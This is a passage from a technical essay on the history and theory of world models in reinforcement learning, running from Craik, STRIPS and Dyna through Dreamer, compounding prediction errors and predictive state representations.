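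Cassandra and colleagues also describe a shortcut, similar to one that Lonnie Chrisman used in 1992. It computes the value of each action in each state as if the agent could see the state, then averages these values using the belief as weights. This assumes that the uncertainty will disappear after the next step. The shortcut therefore gives no value to gathering information, so it fails in many problems.

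The tiger problem, which appears in this paper four years before the longer treatment by Kaelbling and colleagues, shows how uneven the shortcut's results can be. Under the shortcut, the agent opens a door as soon as it is 90% sure that the door is safe. When its hearing is 85% reliable, it reaches that point after hearing the tiger two more times behind one door than behind the other, and opening then is also the best policy. When its hearing is 65% reliable, a lead of four sounds makes it 92% sure, so it opens the door, although the best policy is to wait for a lead of five. If the agent could also stand still without a penalty, it would stand in front of the doors forever and never listen, because it would always expect to see where the tiger is on the next step.

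Reinforcement learning researchers came to hidden states through a different problem, which they call perceptual aliasing. When two situations look alike but need different actions, as in Spaan's two-state world, what an agent learns in one can worsen its behavior in the other. Some researchers had been working on this problem for several years before 1994, without the vocabulary of POMDPs.

### Small-scale models and descriptions of the present

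The idea behind world models is usually traced to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that thought works by modelling reality. He argued that an organism that carries a "small-scale model" of the outside world and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives, choose the best one and react to situations before they arise.

Craik's examples are mostly machines. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor is a set of pulleys and levers that adds up oscillations of different frequencies, so that its output rises and falls like the water level at a given port. Craik considers it a model because it works in the same way as the tide in the relevant respects, even though it looks nothing like the sea. Its user translates the outside process into positions of the mechanism, lets the mechanism run, and translates the result back. Models are useful because they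 are cheaper, faster or more convenient than the real thing. For example, an engineer can think through a bridge design without building each version and sending a train across it.

Craik's account already includes two elements of the later definition, prediction and the use of prediction to compare actions. But it has no states, time steps or probabilities, and Craik described no way for the organism to acquire its model. He also expected every model to break down somewhere, because it differs from the process it imitates.

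In early AI, "world model" meant something other than a next-state predictor. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes a planning program for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The program's "world model" is a set of logical statements about one situation, such as where the robot is, where the boxes are and which spaces are open. The program also has a list of operators, such as "go from x to y" or "push box u from x to y". Each operator has a condition that must hold before the robot can use it, and lists of the statements to delete from the model and add to it.

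Suppose the world model contains the statements "the robot is at a" and "box 1 is at b". To work out what happens if the robot goes to c, STRIPS deletes the first statement and adds "the robot is at c". It leaves the statement about the box alone, because the operator doesn't mention the box. The result is a second world model. STRIPS searches a space of such world models until it finds one in which the goal is true.

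In MDP terms, a world model in STRIPS is a state, and the operators serve as a deterministic transition function. Later writers use "world model" to mean a next-state predictor. STRIPS contains such a predictor, but Nilsson and Fikes do not use the term for it.

The older sense is still in use. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) lists several meanings of "world model", and its examples include the place cells in a rat's brain, which are active when the rat is in a particular location. It identifies a common theme, a function from neural activity to some aspect of the real world. Such a function can give the rat's current location without predicting its next one.

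### Networks that predict

Both senses appear together in *The Learning of World Models By Connectionist Networks* (Sutton and Pinette, 1985). The paper cites Craik and treats the activity in a connectionist network (now usually called a neural network) as a static model of the current situation. The connections between the network's elements model the dynamics. For example, if stimulus A is always followed by stimulus B, a strong connection from A to B represents that fact.

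Their network learned to predict the next stimuli, but its predictions did not depend on actions. The first test used a Markov chain with four states, each with its own stimulus. The network had to predict how often each stimulus would occur in the near future, with each further step discounted by a factor of 0.5. After 1,000 steps, its connection weights were close to half the chain's one-step transition probabilities, as expected from the theory.

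Sutton and Pinette then hid one state by removing its stimulus. Before the change, the network had predicted state 3 from state 1 by way of state 2, through two connections of strength 0.5 each. With state 2 hidden, it could no longer chain one-step predictions, so it learned a two-step prediction through a direct connection from state 1 to state 3 of strength 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5). Sutton and Pinette point out that one-step predictions are enough only if the environment is Markov and reveals its state completely, and that almost no real problem meets these conditions.

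In the final experiment, actions did affect the environment, and the network first explored a larger maze without reward. When the experimenters added a reward, a separate learning mechanism that could use the network's predictions solved the maze much faster than without the exploration phase. The design copied experiments in which rats that had explored a maze without food later learned quickly where the food was.

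Other researchers built networks whose predictions depended on actions, mainly to solve a problem in training controllers. Suppose a network controls a moving cart and has to balance a pole on it. The training signal doesn't specify how hard to push at each moment, only that the pole eventually fell. Researchers can train a second network to predict the next input from the current input and the push, then use it to calculate how a slightly harder push would have changed the outcome and adjust the controller accordingly. Paul Werbos and Michael Jordan designed systems of this kind in the late 1980s.

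Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1990 paper *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* extended the approach to agents that cannot see the full state. Such an agent has what the paper calls a "non-Markovian interface" to its environment, meaning that the agent cannot work out the best action from its current input alone. The system has a controller and a model, both recurrent networks, whose internal activity carries over from one step to the next and so can serve as a memory. The model learns to predict the next input from the last input and the controller's action. Some of the inputs signal "pain" or "pleasure", so the model predicts reward as well.

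The model predicts the next input, not the next state. Even a perfect one would be, in Schmidhuber's words, a model of "the visible parts of the real world".

The main test was to balance a pole without information about velocities, the same problem as with the rolling ball. Before learning, the pole stayed up for about 25 time steps on average. Within a few hundred attempts, some runs lasted more than 1,000 steps, and some from favorable starting positions lasted more than 3,000. The system never learned to balance the pole indefinitely.

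For the best of these results, the experimenters used the equations of the cart and pole instead of a learned model network. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a controller can cope with hidden velocities than that a network can learn the dynamics from partial observations. A second test required a learned model. The system had to imitate a flip-flop, a simple circuit that stores one bit of memory, and it found an acceptable solution in fewer than a million steps in 20 of 30 runs.

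The following year, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) defined the "world model" as a module trained to predict future inputs from previous pairs of inputs and actions, and remarked that people often call such modules "adaptive world models". The paper is about how to collect good training data. Its method rewards the controller for visiting places where the model's predictions are improving, so the controller stops seeking out places where the model already predicts well or where outcomes are pure chance. In an artificial world with 100 states, the model's error fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration.

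### Dyna

The standard example of a world model in early reinforcement learning is Dyna, which Sutton presented in 1990. Dyna uses its model as a substitute for the world, whereas Schmidhuber's model was used to adjust a controller. Sutton wrote in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* that the world model is meant "to mimic the one-step input-output behavior of the real world". The model returns a next state and a reward, as the world does, so the learning program can switch between the model and the world.

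The first version of Dyna has a policy, a world model and an evaluation function that estimates the value of each state. It repeats the following loop:

1. Decide whether this step will be real or imagined.
2. Take a state. In a real step this is the current state, and in an imagined one it can be any state.
3. Let the policy choose an action.
4. Get the next state and the reward, from the world if the step is real and from the world model if it is imagined.
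5. If the step is real, use it to update the world model.
6. Move the value of the starting state closer to the reward plus the discounted value of the next state.
7. If the result was better than the old value suggested, make the policy more likely to choose this action in this state. If it was worse, make it less likely.
8. Return to step 1.

Steps 6 and 7 are the same for real and imagined experience, so the program plans by running its ordinary trial-and-error learning on the imagined kind.

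Sutton tested the system in a maze on a 6-by-9 grid with some squares blocked. The agent could move up, down, left or right. When it reached the goal, it received a reward of 1 and went straight back to the start. It received no reward anywhere else. It knew nothing about the maze in advance. For each real step, the program took 0, 10 or 100 imagined steps, and Sutton averaged the results over 100 runs.

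All three versions got much better with practice, but those with imagined steps improved much faster. With 100 imagined steps per real step, the agent had usually found the shortest path by its fourth trip from start to goal.

The difference comes from how value spreads back from the goal. On the first trip, the agent wanders until it happens to reach the goal. Only the last move earns a reward, so only the last square before the goal gains value. Without imagined steps, each later trip can extend this by one more square, so a path of a dozen or more squares takes many trips to learn. With imagined steps, the program can use the model's record of which moves lead where to update the square before the last one, then the square before that, while the agent is still near the start. Halfway through the second trip, the version without planning had learned one step of the route, while the version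 with 100 imagined steps already had a policy for a large part of the maze.

This speed is measured in real steps, and each real step now comes with 100 extra updates. Those updates are worthwhile if computing is fast and moving a robot is slow.

A learned model can also be out of date, and Sutton tested this by changing the maze. The tests used 10 imagined steps per real step and included a second version of Dyna, Dyna-Q, which stores a value for each pair of state and action. In the first test, Sutton blocked a short path after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. The original Dyna received almost no reward after the change. Dyna-Q found the new path after about 800 steps.

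In the second test, only a long path was open at first. After 3,000 steps, Sutton opened a shortcut and left the long path open. The agent had no reason to doubt its old model, because the model's predictions along the usual route were still correct and its errors were about squares the agent no longer visited. The only system that found the shortcut was a variant of Dyna-Q with a bonus for actions it had not tried for a long time. The bonus made the agent keep checking for changes, so it earned slightly less reward while the maze stayed the same.

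In the paper's section on limitations, Sutton writes that "these results have assumed knowledge of the world state". Every open square in the maze was distinct, and the agent always knew which one it was on, so the problem was an MDP rather than a POMDP. Sutton regards this as a limitation of the experiments, not of the architecture, and the loop does allow something else to be used in place of the state. But if two squares looked the same and the program treated them as one, the model would average their transitions. The imagined steps would then spread values along routes that do not exist.

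In the Dyna paper, Sutton credits Werbos with the general idea of building AI systems that approximate dynamic programming, the standard method for computing optimal behavior from a complete model. He also lists earlier programs, going back to 1981, that combined reinforcement learning with a world model for planning, including a network by Sutton and Pinette.

### Ha and Schmidhuber

The term "world model" became popular much later, after David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber published *World Models* (2018). Their agents played video games from the images on the screen. An image contains thousands of numbers, far too many for a table like Dyna's. A single image also often doesn't show everything that matters.

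The system has three parts. The vision part, V, compresses each image into a short list of numbers, z. The memory part, M, is a recurrent network that takes z and the agent's action and predicts the next z. The controller, C, chooses the actions. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) notes that V encodes each image without access to M's memory. So z describes only a single image, and anything that requires several images, such as an object's speed, has to come from M. In the conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber justify the design on the grounds that a recurrent network in a partially observable environment can base its predictions on a memory of earlier observations.

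M resembles a transition function in that it outputs a probability distribution over the next z instead of a single prediction. *Dropout's Dream Land* (2021) explains that M outputs the weights, centers and widths of several bell curves. To generate a next z, the program picks one curve at random according to the weights, then draws a value from it. M can therefore represent clearly different futures, such as one in which an enemy shoots and one in which it doesn't, without averaging them into a future that never occurs.

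Ha and Schmidhuber trained the parts one after another. V and M learned from recorded play, without a reward. C, the controller, was small enough to train with an evolutionary method, which tries many variants and repeatedly adjusts them toward those with higher scores. The system solved a car-racing game that more traditional methods had not solved from images alone.

A second experiment went further than Dyna, which alternates real and imagined steps. In a game based on the shooter *Doom*, C practised only inside the environment that M generated, and then played the real game successfully. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of cases in which algorithms found unexpected solutions, includes this experiment because an agent that trains inside a learned model "optimizes against the quirks of a neural network". A high score in the model may mean that the controller plays well, or that it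 has found a mistake in the model. The can-collecting robot made the same kind of error when it concluded from four lucky searches that it never needed to recharge. Craik warned that every model breaks down somewhere, and this is a more serious problem when training can reward a program for exploiting the model's mistakes.

Ha and Schmidhuber's paper takes its terminology from a 2015 paper by Schmidhuber and cites predictive models from 1987 and 1990, but it was so influential that some later authors treat it as the origin of world models. *From Masks to Worlds* (2025), a survey of the field, states that the concept originated in reinforcement learning with Ha and Schmidhuber.

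### How much of the usual story holds

The technical definition of a world model comes largely from reinforcement learning and neighboring work on neural networks for control. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, names two origins in 1990, Dyna and Schmidhuber's networks. Both the phrase and the idea are older. STRIPS used the phrase for a state in 1970, and Craik described the idea in 1943. Citations link Craik to Dyna, since the Dyna paper cites Sutton and Pinette, who cite Craik.

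The first world models in reinforcement learning did not come from the POMDP literature. Neither the 1990 Dyna paper nor Schmidhuber's paper of the same year cites Drake, Åström, Sondik or Monahan. Dyna's model came from MDP theory and assumed a visible state. Schmidhuber did work on hidden states, but he used a network with memory rather than a belief computed from known probabilities.

The histories of POMDPs and world models met in 1994, when Cassandra and colleagues recommended the POMDP to AI researchers. They cited Sutton's 1990 work as an example of how AI was using MDPs, and described the assumption of complete observability as a significant obstacle to real applications. The POMDP thus came into AI partly to remove this assumption, under which Sutton had tested Dyna. By then, AI researchers were already using the world model as a next-state predictor.

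## Why a one-step predictor of the next state is enough

Dyna's world model returned only the next state and the reward, although the agent had to plan a route of a dozen or more squares. A one-step model is enough for this because of what "state" means, together with three more assumptions about the world.

### Four premises and a product

The argument assumes that:

1. the world has a state with the Markov property;
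2. the rule by which the state changes stays the same over time;
3. actions enter that rule as inputs;
4. rewards and observations depend only on the state and the action.

The standard definition of a POMDP contains all four premises, but authors often don't state that the rule is constant. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lists this as an explicit assumption. The premise about rewards and observations is the least restrictive. Kaelbling and colleagues note that if an observation also depended on the previous state, enlarging the state would convert the problem to the standard form.

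Suppose an agent starts in state s₀ and carries out a fixed list of actions. By the ordinary rules of probability, the chance that it passes through s₁, s₂ and so on is the chance of s₁, times the chance of s₂ given everything so far, and so on to the end. The Markov property reduces "everything so far" to the present state and action. Because the actions are inputs, later entries on the list carry no information about earlier states. And because the rule stays the same, every factor comes from the same function T:

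$$\Pr(s_1,\dots,s_n\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{n-1})=\prod_{t=0}^{n-1}T(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

The chance of ending in a particular state is the sum of the probabilities of the routes that lead there. In the four-square corridor, a move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, so two moves east from square 1 can turn out in four ways.

| Route | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1 → 1 → 1 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |
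| 1 → 1 → 2 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
| 1 → 2 → 1 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| 1 → 2 → 3 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |

The agent therefore ends on square 1 with probability 0.10, on square 2 with probability 0.09 and on square 3 with probability 0.81. We can calculate this from the one-step probabilities without measuring the effect of two moves. We can use the same one-step probabilities for other sequences, such as moving east and then west, which leaves the agent on squares 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.90, 0.01 and 0.09.

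Most agents don't follow a fixed list but react to what they observe. Let b be the belief about the starting state, and let π(a | h) be the probability that the policy chooses action a after history h. The probability of a whole run of states, actions and observations is then

$$b(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{n-1}\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\,T(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\,O(s_{t+1},a_t,o_{t+1})$$

If the agent changes its behavior, only π changes, so the same T gives predictions for every policy, including untried ones. The expected total reward is the sum of R(s, a) along each run, averaged over all runs weighted by their probabilities.

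A one-step predictor is also smaller. The corridor has four squares and two actions, so T consists of eight probability distributions. Storing a separate distribution for each starting square and each list of 20 moves would take more than four million.

Planning benefits in the same way. Sutton describes Dyna's planning as a series of shallow searches, each typically one action deep, that eventually give the same result as a search of any depth. This works because the stored values already account for later steps.

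### If the rule drifts

If the can-collecting robot's battery ages, so that each month it is less likely to finish a search on a low charge without running out, no single T describes the office. Math Insight's *Discrete dynamical systems as function iteration* gives the simplest fix, which is to make the next state a function of the present state and the time. Including the date in the state also works and makes the rule constant again, but then no state ever repeats. Including the whole past in the state has the same drawback.

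A better approach is to add whatever makes the rule change, such as battery wear, to the state. Wear follows its own rule, and different batteries go through the same stages of wear. If the robot can't measure wear, it can infer it through belief updates, just as it inferred whether the battery was new or old. Zhu's notation includes a separate variable for the environment, which the agent must infer. An agent in an unfamiliar environment may therefore need its history even when it can see the physical state perfectly.

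Some changes follow no rule that the agent could learn. For example, the agent could not have predicted from earlier steps in the run that Sutton would block the short path in Dyna's maze. This limit applies to anything learned from past data, so a model that predicted 50 steps at once would have been just as wrong about the blocked path.

### Why the current observation won't do

The agent's current observation and action may not be enough to determine the probability of the next state. In the corridor, squares 1, 2 and 4 all look blank. Moving east reaches the goal with probability 0 from square 1, 0.9 from square 2 and 0.1 from square 4. The probability of reaching the goal after seeing a blank square and moving east therefore depends on how likely the agent is to be in each of the three squares.

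The same observation and action don't have a single answer, because the answer also depends on the agent's history. For an agent that is equally likely to be on any of the three squares, the answer is 0.33. If it moves east and sees another blank square, the answer for the next move rises to 0.45, and after one more blank square it falls to 0.22. The observation and the action are the same in all three cases.

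A program can still learn a number from recorded pairs of observations and actions, but even in the same corridor, that number will depend on where the recorded agent spent its time. The program will learn a number close to 0.1 if the agent was mostly at the east end, and close to 0.9 if it was usually on square 2.

Chaining such predictions adds to the error. Suppose the program has learned 0.33, which is correct for the first move. Multiplying one-step predictions, which is valid only for states, gives a probability of 0.67 × 0.33 = 0.22 that the agent first reaches the goal on its second move. The true probability is 0.67 × 0.45 = 0.30.

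### A distribution or a single next state

Suppose the corridor is so slippery that a move succeeds only half the time. From square 3, a move east then leads to square 2 or square 4 with equal probability. A program trained to minimize squared error, and limited to predicting a single position, will predict the average, which is square 3. It therefore predicts that the agent stays on the goal, even though the move always takes it to a neighboring square.

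In *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang (2024) notes that this combination of a single prediction and a squared error is common in practice. Jiang also cites earlier experiments in which models that predicted raw images produced configurations the real system can never reach, often with serious errors later in the rollout (a predicted future made by feeding a model's output back in as its next input).

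Predicting a single next state is enough if the world is deterministic and the state is complete, as in Dyna's maze or with a Rubik's cube. It can also be enough in a random world if small differences in the state make only small differences to the value. The classic case is a system whose next state is a linear function of the state and action plus Gaussian noise, with a penalty that grows with the square of the deviation from a target. Zhu explains that the best controller for such a system treats its estimate of the state as if it were the true state.

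A deterministic function also works in general if a random draw is one of its inputs. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proves that the transitions of any finite MDP can be split into a set of deterministic functions and a random choice among them, with probabilities that depend on the action but not on the state. The corridor needs two functions, "one square east unless there is a wall" and "one square west unless there is a wall". The action "east" selects the eastward function with probability 0.9.

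### What partial observability adds

When the agent can see the state, anyone can check T against a record of what happened by counting how often s′ followed s and a. In a POMDP the record contains no states. The model can be tested only on its predictions of observations, and these need more than T:

$$\Pr(o\mid h,a)=\sum_{s'}O(s',a,o)\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)$$

The denominator of the belief update is the probability of the next observation, given the current belief and the action. It combines the transition function, the observation function and the belief, so an error in one can hide an error in another.

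The robot's charge meter is right 80% of the time, and a high battery stays high after a search with probability 0.8. If the robot starts with a high battery and searches once, the meter then shows "high" with probability 0.68. A perfect meter would show "high" just as often if the battery stayed high with probability 0.68. Repeating this one-search experiment, each time from a high battery, therefore can't distinguish the two explanations.

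A second search can distinguish the unreliable meter from the perfect one, but only over several thousand trials. After one "high" reading, the unreliable meter shows "high" again with probability 0.666, and the perfect meter with probability 0.68. If the meter always showed "high", its readings would carry no information about the battery, and every T would fit equally well however much data we collected.

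Under partial observability, a next-state predictor still determines how the state evolves, but its predictions cannot be tested until someone adds an observation function. Without one, even the state labels are arbitrary.

### Errors that compound

The product formula is exact if T is exact, but a learned model has errors, and a rollout feeds each error into the next prediction. Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, argue that this compounding of errors "plagues planning and undermines model-based reinforcement learning".

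For a deterministic world, the standard bound takes two lines to derive. Suppose the model's one-step prediction is never further than ε from the truth. Let L be the largest factor by which one step of the world can stretch the distance between two states under the same action. If the rollout is off by eₖ after k steps, the next step stretches that error to at most L·eₖ and adds a new error of at most ε. Starting from the correct state, this gives

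$$e_{k+1}\le\varepsilon+L\,e_k,\qquad\text{so}\qquad e_n\le\varepsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{n-1})$$

| Stretching factor L | Bound after 1 step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | ε | 6.5ε | 10ε |
| 1 | ε | 10ε | 100ε |
| 1.1 | ε | 16ε | 138,000ε |

If the starting state is also uncertain, *SJEPA* (2026) adds a term for that error, which can be multiplied by L at every step. The error shrinks if L is below 1, as it is for an object coming to rest. It can grow if L is above 1, as it is for a ball that clips the edge of an obstacle, where a tiny difference in position sends the ball in another direction. Li, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Myopic World Models*, consider values above 1 normal for chaotic systems and for robots that handle objects.

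The bound describes the worst case, so the actual error has to be measured. Li and colleagues compared three models on a simulated humanoid, using recordings of a skilled controller with some random actions mixed in. MoSim has some physics built in and learns one-step predictions. ADM learned from sequences of up to three steps. DPWM, their own model, predicts the final state directly from the starting state and the whole list of actions. The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted final state.

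| Steps ahead | MoSim | ADM | DPWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| 16 | 9.25 | 28.5 | 1.90 |
| 100 | 17.5 | 49.5 | 5.78 |
| 200 | 20.4 | 51.0 | 7.78 |

The errors of the two step-by-step models rose steeply at first and then leveled off, probably because a simulated body has a limited range of positions. On some other tasks, MoSim's rollouts became numerically unstable and produced no prediction at 200 steps. But on a running task with random actions, MoSim was more accurate than DPWM at 200 steps, with an error of 0.32 compared with 0.51.

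Other measurements are just as mixed. *SmallWorlds* (2025) found that error grew exponentially for MoSim but much more slowly for three other models. In one task the error fell over time, probably because a spinning object came to rest. *A 3D Isovist World Model* (2026) presents a model that predicts the shape of the space visible from a point in a city. Its mean error was 3.6 meters after one 10-meter step, 5.1 after two and 6.5 after three, so the error grew more slowly than the number of steps. The designers had trained this model partly on its own predictions.

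Jiang doubts that rollouts are the real culprit. A standard result, the simulation lemma, compares a policy's true expected return J with the return Ĵ that a model T̂ predicts for it:

$$|\hat J-J|\;\le\;\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{s'}\big|\hat T(s,a,s')-T(s,a,s')\big|\Big]$$

V_max is the largest possible return, and the average is over the states and actions that the policy encounters in the real world. Relative to V_max, the error grows only in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), the effective length of the run. Jiang points out that this is about the best possible for any method that learns from single steps, and that the error of popular model-free methods can grow with the square of that length.

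In the corridor, the prediction error grows only mildly. Suppose a model has every move succeed with probability 0.85 instead of 0.9, so its one-step probabilities are off by 5 percentage points. If an agent starts on square 1 and keeps moving east, the model's prediction is off by 9 points after two moves and 11 after three. The error then shrinks to about 6 points in the long run.

This is compatible with a bound that reaches 138,000ε because the two results measure error differently. The simulation lemma compares probabilities, so it doesn't take into account how close a wrong prediction is to the true state. If a deterministic model puts a ball one millimeter from its true position, it gives the true position a probability of zero. Its error is then at the maximum from the first step, and the lemma provides no useful guarantee. Jiang concludes that the main problem is the one-step error,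 which common training methods don't reduce in the sense that the theory requires.

When distances between states are defined, Asadi and colleagues instead measure how far probability must move to turn the predicted distribution into the true one. The bound with L then holds for random worlds too. It uses the smaller of the world's and the model's stretching factors, which is a reason to keep a learned model smooth. The bound is tight for deterministic linear models, so no better proof could remove the exponential growth.

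A planner can also exploit the model's errors, as a controller can when it trains inside a learned model of a game. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls for models whose errors stay bounded over the planning horizon, not just models with low one-step error.

### Predicting many steps at once

If feeding predictions back in causes trouble, one alternative is to predict several steps ahead directly. Asadi, Kim and colleagues proposed this in 2019, and DPWM does it for up to 100 steps in training. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (Song, Wang and Li, 2026) uses a model that takes a state and a block of actions and returns the whole block of future states in one call. This also saves time, since a one-step model has to finish each prediction before it can start the next. On 19 simulated humanoid tasks, the method had the best average performance of those compared.

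Models that predict many steps ahead directly, such as DPWM, are another way to compute what a one-step predictor computes by repetition. In a deterministic world, the 100-step function that DPWM approximates is the one-step function applied 100 times. Li and colleagues write that direct prediction "relocates" the difficulty, because it removes the rollout error but the function to learn becomes more complicated as the number of steps grows. When they trained DPWM on at most 50 steps, its error rose sharply beyond 50.

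Their most informative test kept ADM's architecture and changed only its training, from at most 3 steps to at most 100. On normalized data, the error at 200 steps fell from 0.89 to 0.35, close to DPWM's 0.32, but the one-step error rose from 0.14 to 0.34. Much of the long-range error therefore came from training on short predictions, and a model that processes the actions in order can avoid it. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) similarly uses a predictor that advances one step at a time, but trains it to reduce errors over its own multi-step rollouts as well. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) describes one-step predictors as a common design, but criticizes the long chain of calls that planning with them requires.

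A one-step model is easier to learn from recorded data. If the recorded agent chooses between two actions at random, any particular sequence of 20 actions occurs about once in a million runs, whereas a given state and action may recur many times in a single run. Jiang proves that even in a deterministic world, a method that learns only from the rewards along whole action sequences may need exponentially more data, despite good coverage of every relevant state and action. A network that generalizes from similar sequences can do better than this worst case, as DPWM evidently does.

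In a random world, a fixed list of actions also leaves out the agent's ability to react. Jiang gives an example in which the first step leads to state A or state C with equal probability. Going left in A or right in C earns 1, and the other choices earn nothing. A false model predicts that the first step always leads to state B, where either choice earns 0.5. If both models are rolled out along recorded action lists and scored by the squared error in predicted reward, the false model's average error is 0.25 and the true model's is 0.5, because the true model often draws A when the recorded step led to C. But an agent that observes the state before choosing always earns 1, while the false model predicts 0.5.

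A one-step model can easily simulate such an agent, because the policy can choose again after every imagined step. Song and colleagues recover part of this ability by carrying out only the first action of each block and then choosing a new block. *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (2026) uses a model that takes a policy instead of a fixed list of actions and predicts the states that the policy will lead to over a range of horizons. Planning with this model worked better than planning over single actions, especially on long tasks. Its predictions apply only to policies like those it was trained on, whereas an accurate T would give predictions for any policy.

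## What serves as the state when only observations are available

A next-state predictor needs a state as its input, but the agent in a POMDP never receives one. It has only its history of observations and actions, so it has to compute whatever it uses as the state from that history. The four main candidates are the history itself, the belief state, a vector that a neural network learns to compute, and a list of predictions about future observations.

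### The history and the belief state

Zhu writes the history at time t as

$$h_t=(o_0,a_0,o_1,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},o_t)$$

The agent updates the history by appending its latest action and observation. The history always has the Markov property, but it grows at every step. The four-square corridor has two actions and two possible observations, so there are up to 4²⁰, or about a trillion, different histories of 20 steps.

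An agent can save space by keeping only the last k steps of its history. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) gives an example in which no value of k is enough. The agent is on one of five squares in a row but can't see which. The action "float" moves it one square left or right with equal probability, unless the end of the row blocks the move. The action "reset" takes it to the rightmost square. The agent observes a 1 if it resets while already on that square, and a 0 otherwise.

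Just after a reset, another reset is certain to produce a 1. After one or two floats the probability is 0.5, after three or four it is 0.375, and it keeps falling toward 0.2. If an agent remembers only its last four steps and all were floats, it can't tell whether it has floated four times or forty. If it remembers the last k steps and k is large, the error is tiny, because the thirtieth float changes almost nothing. The error can be much worse for a robot that reads a sign at the start of a long corridor and needs the information at the other end. If the corridor takes more than k steps, the robot no longer remembers what the sign said.

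The belief state has a fixed size (four probabilities in the corridor) and can reflect observations from any point in the past. But computing it requires a list of states and the functions T and O, and an agent still learning about its world has none of these. Algorithms can try to learn T and O from observations. In 2001, Littman and colleagues judged that such algorithms worked only if they started from an approximately correct model, and that simple records of recent history were often more effective in practice.

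### A learned latent state

A latent state is a vector that a learned function computes from the history. The best-known example is in Dreamer, a series of reinforcement learning agents. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third generation, DreamerV3, which learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings.

DreamerV3's world model is a recurrent state-space model. Its state has two parts, a memory vector m and a code z. (The paper writes h for the memory, which here stands for the history.) At each step, the model does the following:

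1. It computes the new memory from the old memory, the old code and the last action: $m_t=f(m_{t-1},z_{t-1},a_{t-1})$.
2. From the memory alone, it predicts a probability distribution $p(z_t\mid m_t)$ over the new code.
3. When the new image $x_t$ arrives, an encoder computes a second distribution $q(z_t\mid m_t,x_t)$, and the model draws the code from it.
4. From the memory and the code together, it predicts the reward, whether the episode continues, and the image itself.

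Steps 1 and 2 make a prediction and step 3 corrects it, in the same order as in the belief update. Unlike the vision part of Ha and Schmidhuber's system, DreamerV3's encoder also receives the memory, so the same image can lead to different codes. To imagine a future, the model skips step 3 and draws the code from its own prediction, so it needs no images. DreamerV3 trains its policy on imagined runs of 16 time steps.

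Training minimizes the sum of three losses, $\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}+\mathcal L_{\text{dyn}}+0.1\,\mathcal L_{\text{rep}}$. The first penalizes wrong predictions of the image, the reward and the end of the episode. The other two compare the distributions from steps 2 and 3:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{dyn}}=\max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\mathrm{sg}(q)\,\|\,p]\big),\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{rep}}=\max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p)]\big)$$

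KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the prediction p fits the distribution q that the encoder produces given the image. sg ("stop gradient") means that training treats the term inside as fixed. So the dynamics loss moves the predictions toward the codes, while the representation loss, with a tenth of the weight, makes the codes easier to predict.

Codes that contain no information are the easiest to predict, but two features of the design discourage them. The image loss penalizes codes that leave out what the image shows, and because of the "max", a divergence below 1 does not push the codes to be more predictable. A divergence of 1 is roughly the surprise at an outcome predicted with 37% probability.

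Hafner and colleagues call the result "Markovian representations", but none of the losses guarantees the Markov property. Training teaches the network to retain whatever improves its predictions within the training sequences. If a fact becomes relevant only after a delay much longer than a training sequence, training does not teach the network to store it.

Other versions of Dreamer keep this general plan but change the memory. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares DreamerV3 with two of them, TWISTER and R2I. TWISTER uses a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, and R2I uses a structured state-space model, which is designed for long sequences.

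Dreamer 4 is the newest version of Dreamer on Hafner's website. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) first train a network to compress video frames into codes and reconstruct the frames from those codes. They then freeze this network and train a transformer to predict the next frame's codes from earlier codes and actions. In *Minecraft*, the transformer uses the last 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds of play.

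Human players could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall, inside the model, compared with five in the best earlier model. An agent that practised only inside the model then found a diamond in 0.7% of hour-long episodes of the real game. Finding one takes a person about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and no earlier agent had done it from recordings alone.

Dreamer 4 in effect returns to a fixed-length history, with k = 192 and learned codes in place of raw images. It also shares the weakness of such histories, since the model is consistent over only 9.6 seconds and items in the player's inventory sometimes change over time.

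### States made of predictions

Littman and colleagues proposed describing a situation by what would happen if the agent took various actions. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, such as "move east, see the goal". Its prediction is the probability of getting those observations if the agent takes those actions. A predictive state representation (PSR) is a list of tests whose predictions determine the prediction for every other test.

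In the corridor, two short tests separate the three blank squares, and a longer one separates square 1 from the goal square.

| Square | East, goal | West, goal | East, blank, east, goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
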